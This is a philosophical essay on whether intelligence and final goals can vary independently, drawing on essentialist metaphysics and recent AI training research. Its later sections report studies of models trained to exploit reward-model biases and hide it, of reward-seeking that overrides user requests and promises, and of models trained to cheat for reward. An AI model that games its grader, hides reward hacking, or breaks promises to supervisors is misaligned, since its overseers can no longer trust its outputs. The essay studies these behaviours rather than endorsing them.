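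Enoch imagines a sceptic who accepts that agents necessarily have this aim but says he would be happy to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the aim. Even if the aim gives agents reasons, the sceptic still wants to know why he should be an agent. Similarly, chess players try to checkmate their opponents, but that doesn't give you a reason to attack someone's king unless you have a reason to play chess.

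Defenders of views like Velleman's reply that nobody can opt out of agency, since only an agent can ask whether to be one. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid something doesn't give us a reason to care about it. His sceptic wants a reason, so it may not matter whether the sceptic could become a shmagent. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about what could exist, so it requires that something could be clever without having the aim. If every possible planner cared about others, Bostrom's thesis would be false even if nobody had a reason to care.

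Let D be the dispositions that make something good at prediction and planning, and let A be the aim that intelligence is said to require. If the essentialist says that the profile of intelligence is D together with A, it follows that nothing can have intelligence without A, but not that nothing can have D without A. She therefore has to add that D without A is impossible. Dispositional essentialists accept the same point about charge, since they allow that there could be particles that follow an inverse-cube law and deny only that these would have charge.

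This makes most of her metaphysics unnecessary. Showing that nothing has D without A would refute the orthogonality thesis, whether or not intelligence is a power. Without that, proving that intelligence is a power with A in its nature only settles which planners should be called intelligent.

An essentialist might try to show that an aim belongs to intelligence by its nature by comparing intelligence with gold. Chemists can't make a metal with gold's colour, density and resistance to rust but without 79 protons in each atom, because the number of protons explains those features. The essentialist needs an aim that explains planning skill in the same way, so that the skill would disappear without it. Even this might not be enough, because some other substance might behave much like gold in a world with different particles, and she needs the aim to be indispensable to planners made of anything.

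Some of these aims do seem indispensable. An agent would plan badly without a mechanism that keeps its predictions accurate, and it would not plan at all if it saw nothing as worth pursuing. The second point is much of what Aquinas means when he says that every agent acts for an end. But a paperclip maximizer can meet both conditions. Requiring concern for others or the pursuit of power for its own sake would rule out many more goals, but it is hard to see why a planner would get worse without either, since the paperclip machine planned its ten years perfectly while pursuing steel only as a means.

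### Machines without intellect

Some Thomists make the nearby capacity central to their view of AI, though not by that name. Costa says that inert matter could never acquire an intellectual soul. Aquinas argues for this from the premise that the intellect can know the natures of all bodies. If it worked through a bodily organ, that organ's nature would stop it from knowing the natures of other bodies, just as a bitter taste on a feverish person's tongue stops them from tasting anything sweet. He concludes that the intellect can't be a body or use one as its organ.

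Costa adds that computers carry out one instruction after another and get their information through images and data, so they "know" things only in a different sense of the word. Costa admits that humans also get their information through images, so the main difference must be the grasp of universals and essences, which Costa thinks machines lack altogether.

Costa takes comfort from the claim that no machine can have an intellect. But if that is true, the machines people build have cleverness at most, and Costa's reason for trusting a true intellect doesn't apply to cleverness. Costa complains that modern thinkers reduce the intellect to a calculating engine that finds efficient means to whatever the will has chosen, but on Costa's own account of computers, a dangerous machine would fit that description.

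A Thomist could close this gap by arguing that nothing without an intellect could plan well enough to threaten people. Costa, for instance, says that reason can discern mathematical and physical laws and that AI cannot. But a machine can use a law without grasping it in Costa's sense. If it finds a correct proof or correctly predicts how a material will behave, it can use the result in its plans. The Thomist's argument also concerns how capable machines can become, not which goals a capable machine could have.

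The Thomist view of machines even supports a version of the orthogonality thesis. If will comes only with intellect, nothing in a machine without an intellect inclines it towards good ends or away from bad ones.

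## How to tell which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible

Nothing in the idea of good planning seems to require concern for others, or any other aim that would rule out a paperclip maximizer. The essentialist may still say that nothing could plan that well without such an aim, since a requirement can be real without being obvious. People could test this claim by imagining the agent it rules out, trying to build it, or looking for laws that connect planning with such an aim. How much each method proves depends partly on what makes things possible.

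### Imagining an agent and building one

As the example of gold shows, an essentialist can give little weight to how easily people conceive of a brilliant paperclip maximizer. She can add that they imagine it in very little detail, picturing the factories and the piles of wire but not how the machine works out its plans. People can just as easily picture a wheel that turns forever and drives a mill, because they leave out the energy that the mill uses.

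The wheel is a better comparison than gold. Something could look exactly like gold without being gold, but anything that predicts and plans extremely well is intelligent in Bostrom's sense, whatever its inner nature. The imagined planner might still be impossible, like the wheel, if no arrangement of parts could plan that well and care only about paperclips.

Building an agent with a given combination of intelligence and goals would show that the combination is possible, because whatever exists is possible on every view. Showing that the actual laws of nature allow such an agent would also be enough, since Humeans and essentialists agree that whatever those laws allow is possible. If someone did build one, it would be hard to tell which goals it had, because a machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants power might behave alike for years.

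Evidence that intelligence and a goal are connected is more contentious. Suppose engineers spend decades trying to build good planners that don't care about people, always fail, and discover a law that explains the failures. A Humean would say that the law could have been different, so such planners exist in other possible worlds. The orthogonality thesis would then be true, but it would give nobody in our world a reason to be afraid. An essentialist would say that the law comes from the natures of the properties involved, and so holds wherever those properties exist.

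| Finding | Humean's conclusion | Essentialist's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer | It is probably possible | Very little |
| Someone builds one | It is possible | It is possible |
| The actual laws allow one, but nobody builds it | It is possible | It is possible |
| The actual laws rule one out | It is possible under other laws | It is impossible for anything with the properties that planners have here |

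The essentialist's last conclusion is narrower than it looks, because a world with different particles might contain planners that work in some other way.

### Possibility as what things have the power to bring about

Some philosophers think that whether something is possible depends on what powers things have. Andrea Borghini and Neil Williams defended this idea in 2008, and Barbara Vetter developed it in her book *Potentiality* (2015). As Yates states the theory in *A Strange Kind of Power*, something is possible if and only if one or more things have a power for it to be true, and necessary if and only if nothing has a power for it to be false. Yates could have been an astronaut, for example, if some way of combining the powers of actual things would have led to his becoming one.

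The theory's main attraction is that it explains what is possible in terms of ordinary objects. David Lewis held that a talking donkey is possible because one exists in another world as real as ours. Vetter complains that nobody could have evidence for or against such donkeys, whereas people can study the powers of the things around them.

Vetter's "potentialities" include dispositions and abilities. She identifies each by its manifestation alone, and says that they come in degrees. A wine glass and a steel girder both have the potentiality to break, but the glass has it to a much higher degree. Things can have potentialities together, as when two people can lift a piano that neither could lift alone. Something can also have a potentiality to acquire another potentiality. A child who can't play the violin can learn to, so it is possible for her to play it.

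Yates found a problem with the theory in its simplest form, where powers are only powers to cause things:

1. Nothing has the power to make it false that 2 + 2 = 4. So, according to the theory, it is necessary that 2 + 2 = 4.
2. Nothing has the power to make it true either, because causes can't affect arithmetic. So, according to the theory, it is not possible that 2 + 2 = 4.
3. But whatever is necessary is true, and whatever is true is possible. So from step 1 it follows that it *is* possible that 2 + 2 = 4, which contradicts step 2.

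His repair is to count something as possible if it is true or if something has the power to bring it about. Vetter prefers to find a power for 2 + 2 to equal 4. The more disposed a vase is to break, the less disposed it is to stay whole, and a vase with no disposition to break would be maximally disposed to stay whole. Nothing has any disposition for 2 + 2 not to equal 4, so whatever makes the sum true, perhaps the numbers themselves, must be maximally disposed to make it true.

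Yates replies that opposite dispositions don't always balance in this way. If a woman's singing has nothing to do with the weather, rain disposes her neither to sing nor to keep quiet. Vetter answers that the true opposite of being made to sing by rain is *not* being made to sing by rain, and the woman is as disposed to that as anyone could be. This saves the principle but makes it hard to distinguish having the opposite disposition from simply lacking the original one, and Vetter concedes that the distinction is thin.

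The dispute hardly affects intelligent agents, because people who disagree about arithmetic can agree that things have the power to cause agents to exist. Yates's repair also explains directly why building a paperclip maximizer would prove that one is possible.

### The orthogonality thesis in terms of powers

On this theory, the orthogonality thesis means that for more or less any level of intelligence and more or less any final goal, some actual thing has the power to produce an agent with both, or the power to acquire such a power, and so on.

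The chain for a paperclip maximizer might start with sand, which people can refine into silicon. Engineers and factories can turn the silicon into chips. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to write the program, but people can learn things they don't know. If the last link is a power to write a program that plans brilliantly and has making paperclips as its only goal, the agent is possible. The agent would still be possible if each step were extremely unlikely, because Vetter accepts potentialities of very low degree. This fits Bostrom's thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible "in principle".

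The restated thesis is harder to prove than the Humean version. Someone who accepts recombination, and thinks it covers intelligence and goals, can conclude at once that every pairing of the two is possible. A dispositional essentialist has to show, for each kind of goal, that something could produce agents with that goal. But the restated thesis is harder to refute by argument, because the essentialist has to show that nothing has the power to produce a given agent by any route.

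A dispositional essentialist can still object that if intelligence has a certain aim by nature, nothing has the power to produce an intelligent planner without that aim, even if engineers seem close to making one. The theory of powers doesn't settle whether she is right, but it implies that both sides should look for evidence about what people and machines can produce.

### Stuart Armstrong's constructions

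Stuart Armstrong tries to supply such evidence in *General purpose intelligence* by describing how agents with almost any goal could come about. He begins with ideal agents. Anything that can measure progress towards a goal can reward an agent for making progress. AIXI, the idealised agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, is at least as good as any other agent at collecting reward, to within a fixed margin, whatever the reward signal. No computer could run AIXI in full, but computable versions such as AIXI-tl come close to its performance. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. He concludes that the thesis seems true in this extreme case.

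An essentialist can accept the mathematics but deny that it describes any possible thing, because nothing has the power to produce AIXI or a computer outside the universe. AIXI-tl is a better example, because a large enough computer could run it. But AIXI-tl cares only about its own sensory data, which include its reward. If someone rewards it for making paperclips, it makes them to get the reward, and it would presumably stop if it found an easier way to get the same signal. Changing the reward rule therefore changes what the agent does without clearly changing what it wants. So AIXI-tl would not be a counterexample for an essentialist who thought that every intelligent agent must want reward.

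Armstrong next considers agents that could exist in our world. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with a goal G, that designs a physically possible AI to achieve G. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, he says, because if the design would work, the AI could exist. The essentialist can accept this but deny that any such design would work, however brilliant the designer.

She can also point out that the agent that serves G best need not have goal G. Suppose that every intelligent agent necessarily wants knowledge. A super-agent that wanted paperclips could build a machine that wants knowledge and teach it something new for every thousand paperclips it made. The machine would then make many paperclips, but only as a means to knowledge. This answer protects her claim about final goals, but it gives no reason to think the machine would be safe.

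Armstrong lists seven claims that someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to accept about some goal G. The first is that no efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world. He says the other six follow from it, including the claims that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G and that no evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. So the list shows how much the denial implies but gives no independent reason to reject it.

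The item Armstrong thinks conflicts most with what we know of human nature is that even a rich society, highly motivated to achieve G, would fail. The essentialist shouldn't accept this, because people who faced death if they didn't make paperclips would make them very efficiently. She should say instead that the members' final goal is to stay alive, and that the society as a whole has no final goals. But Armstrong says that something has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that test the society has the goal of making paperclips. She would need to explain why a society can be intelligent without having the aims that intelligence requires.

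#### From people to superintelligent machines

For machines about as intelligent as people, Armstrong starts from the variety of human goals. He says we could presumably build an AI with any goal a person has ever had, for instance by digitally copying that person's brain. The people themselves are better evidence than these hypothetical copies, because they existed. His examples include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. Ishii's case shows that high human intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, but it doesn't show that someone could want *only* one thing, since he presumably had many ordinary desires too.

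Armstrong suggests taking a mind like that of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips" to get beyond human goals. He admits this is speculative. For an essentialist it also begs the question, because she doubts that anyone could swap the goal without changing the rest of the mind.

His other methods avoid the swap. An AI could contain two parts that work like a gunman and his victim. The gunman only has to check whether the system is making progress towards G, and punish the victim if it isn't. The victim does all the work that takes intelligence, in order to survive. Another method is to take a machine that loves humanity and offer it something it wants in return for pursuing G for one day, then switch it off before giving it the reward and make the same offer to a fresh copy the next day. In both cases the essentialist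 can say that the intelligent part keeps whatever goals its nature requires, but the system as a whole still pursues G.

The Oracle is harder for her to explain away. Armstrong uses this name for a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone adopted a certain policy. Anyone who could build an Oracle could connect it to an ordinary AI with goal G. That AI would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the action that was best for G. The combined system would be superintelligent and have goal G.

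The essentialist could reply that the Oracle is intelligent and so has the required aim. If that aim were concern for people, the Oracle might refuse to help, or lie, but only if the concern were strong enough to control what it says. Even then, people with other aims could use predictions the Oracle had made for someone else, just as a smuggler can use a tide table made for fishermen. The essentialist has to claim either that an Oracle would foresee and prevent every such use, or that nothing could predict so well without acting on its predictions.

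Armstrong claims only that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he claimed that if people can build human-level AIs, they can build them with "any goal". In the published version he changed this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals". He also admits that his arguments are less effective against incompleteness, the view that some kinds of goal are out of reach, than against convergence. The essentialist needs to defend only incompleteness.

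### Training one model towards different goals

AI developers can now change what a model seems to care about by training it further. Because the resulting models exist, even an essentialist has to accept them as evidence of which combinations are possible, provided that the training changed a goal and left the model's intelligence intact.

In 2025, four teams investigated a language model whose trainers had taught it to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication for other researchers to practise on. A model can be capable enough to pursue and hide the aim of pleasing a faulty scoring program, which nobody would call a natural aim of intelligence.

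Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, come closer to an experiment on orthogonality. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please its user, one its grader, and one the leadership of OpenAI. They then taught each version that these authorities wanted different styles of Python code. On a set of short programming tasks, each version favored the style of the authority it had been trained to please, though all three came from the same model. But the test measured the style of the code, not its quality, so it doesn't show that the three versions were equally capable.

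Ability matters because an essentialist expects a model to lose some of its intelligence if it loses an aim that intelligence requires. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times. Each run used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and the model chose its own reward, from 0 to 9, for each answer. The resulting models were very different. One was a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, another gave itself top marks for a "complete and well-structured draft", and another produced hyphenated nonsense.

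Zhong calls this a toy project. A persona also differs from a final goal, since a model can talk like a Party loyalist without pursuing anything. The model that produced nonsense lost some of its ability along with its old character, so it isn't an example of equal intelligence with a new goal. The more coherent models are better examples, but their intelligence is low.

Training can also make good behaviour spread. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. The models improved in other fields too, and became more resistant to later training in harmful behaviour. This doesn't suggest that the traits belong to intelligence, because the researchers had to train the models to have them.

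### Do capable models come to want reward?

The main evidence that a particular aim comes with ability concerns reward. During reinforcement learning, some models start to reason about what their grader will reward, and they produce that even when the user has asked for something else. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, someone asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

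To measure this tendency, they train two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learns that graders reward a certain feature, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that another authority wants the opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

grader gap = (rate when the grader likes it and the other authority doesn't) − (rate when the other authority likes it and the grader doesn't)

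Suppose the first copy writes the compact loops in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The 50-point gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The gap would be −50 if the model sided equally strongly with the other authority, and about 0 if the model ignored both. Teaching a model only what its grader likes would be less informative, because the model might infer that users like the same thing and use it for their sake.

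Højmark and colleagues used the method on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion.

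Although this looks like the pattern an essentialist would hope to find, an aim that grows as a model learns to solve harder problems, it doesn't show that the models share a *final* goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means, for example to avoid modification. Two other models in the same work, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, also differed. The grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b but far less for a version of Kimi K2.5.

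The effect also did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempted replication in which the later version was not a reward-seeker. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, and reward-seeking may begin only after more training than Olmo received. But if the training improved Olmo's abilities, as such training normally does, Olmo became more intelligent without acquiring the aim.

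#### Why traits spread

An account of why traits spread during training makes an essentialist reading even less likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, two right and two wrong, and one round of training makes each right answer twice as likely as each wrong one. Each right answer now has a probability of 1/3 and each wrong one 1/6. Suppose some answers are also chatty, and nobody rewards chattiness.

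| Which answers are chatty | Chatty share before | Chatty share after |
|---|---|---|
| Both right answers | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One right and one wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both wrong answers | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The Price equation gives the change directly. Let z be 1 for a chatty answer and 0 for any other, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, which is 4/3 for right answers and 2/3 for wrong ones. The change in the chatty share is

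average of (w × z) − (average of w) × (average of z)

When both right answers are chatty, this is 2/3 − 1 × 1/2 = 1/6, as in the table. In the researchers' artificial example, a trait that didn't affect the reward rose when it accompanied good answers and fell when it accompanied bad ones. The trait couldn't change when no answer showed it.

Whether a trait spreads or declines depends on what it accompanies in a particular course of training, and a trainer can reverse the direction by changing the examples. The equation is mathematical, so it holds in every possible world, but it contains no term for any goal. An essentialist would have to find a goal that accompanies success in every possible course of training.

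Wanting reward may be the nearest thing to such an aim, because it is useful in any environment that gives rewards. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a general framework for measuring which pressures make traits more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* finds the same in a toy model, where reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. Each time the starting probability falls tenfold, the variety has to grow by about the same factor to make up for it.

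Even so, this only shows what training with rewards favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motivations are at least as plausible as wanting reward on the current task. For instance, a model that wanted to be the version its developers keep might do equally well in training. If several aims lead to the same success, a model doesn't need any particular one of them to succeed.

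### Values learned from human writing

Francis Heylighen gives a different reason to think that ability comes with values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that no agent could examine every possible course of action. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly all its options, and Heylighen thinks that it uses its values to decide what to ignore.

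He says language models learn to do this from human writing, where knowledge and values are mixed together. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models.

The argument shows that a planner must be able to judge what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal. A chess program discards moves that hurt its chances of winning. A paperclip maximizer would likewise discard plans that yield few paperclips, and it could use everything people have written about steel. Human writing also includes crime novels and the speeches of tyrants, so a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too.

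Heylighen himself says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and that users sometimes get around this training. If a model's knowledge and values were inseparable, a model that knew how to make a bomb wouldn't need this training. He also says that all of an AI system's preferences are acquired and that it takes its goals from its users, which is closer to Bostrom's view than to the essentialist's.

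### What a sample of goals can show

Bostrom's thesis is about more or less all combinations of intelligence and goals, while each trained model is at most one example. No number of examples will cover every goal, and sixty runs can miss even fairly common outcomes. A persona that appeared in one run in twenty on average would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of never appearing in 60 runs. All of Zhong's runs also began from the same model, so anything they had in common might come from that model and not from intelligence.

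A small sample can count much more heavily against the essentialist, because she claims that *every* intelligent agent has a certain aim. Once she names the aim, one clear case of an intelligent agent without it refutes her claim. But a clear case is hard to find, because a model that always makes paperclips might have a concern for people too weak to affect its choices, and no behavioural test could rule this out.

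If every trained model had the same aim, that wouldn't prove the essentialist right either, because developers use similar methods, similar designs and much of the same human writing, and any of these could explain the similarity. She would need researchers to remove the aim from very different systems by very different means, find that planning got worse each time, and explain why. Peter Railton suggests that moral sensitivity may be hard to remove without damaging other abilities. To test this, researchers could train several unrelated models to be indifferent to people and then give them planning problems that don't involve people, such as routing pipes or scheduling machines. If the models did worse even at those, the essentialist's opponents would need to explain the result.
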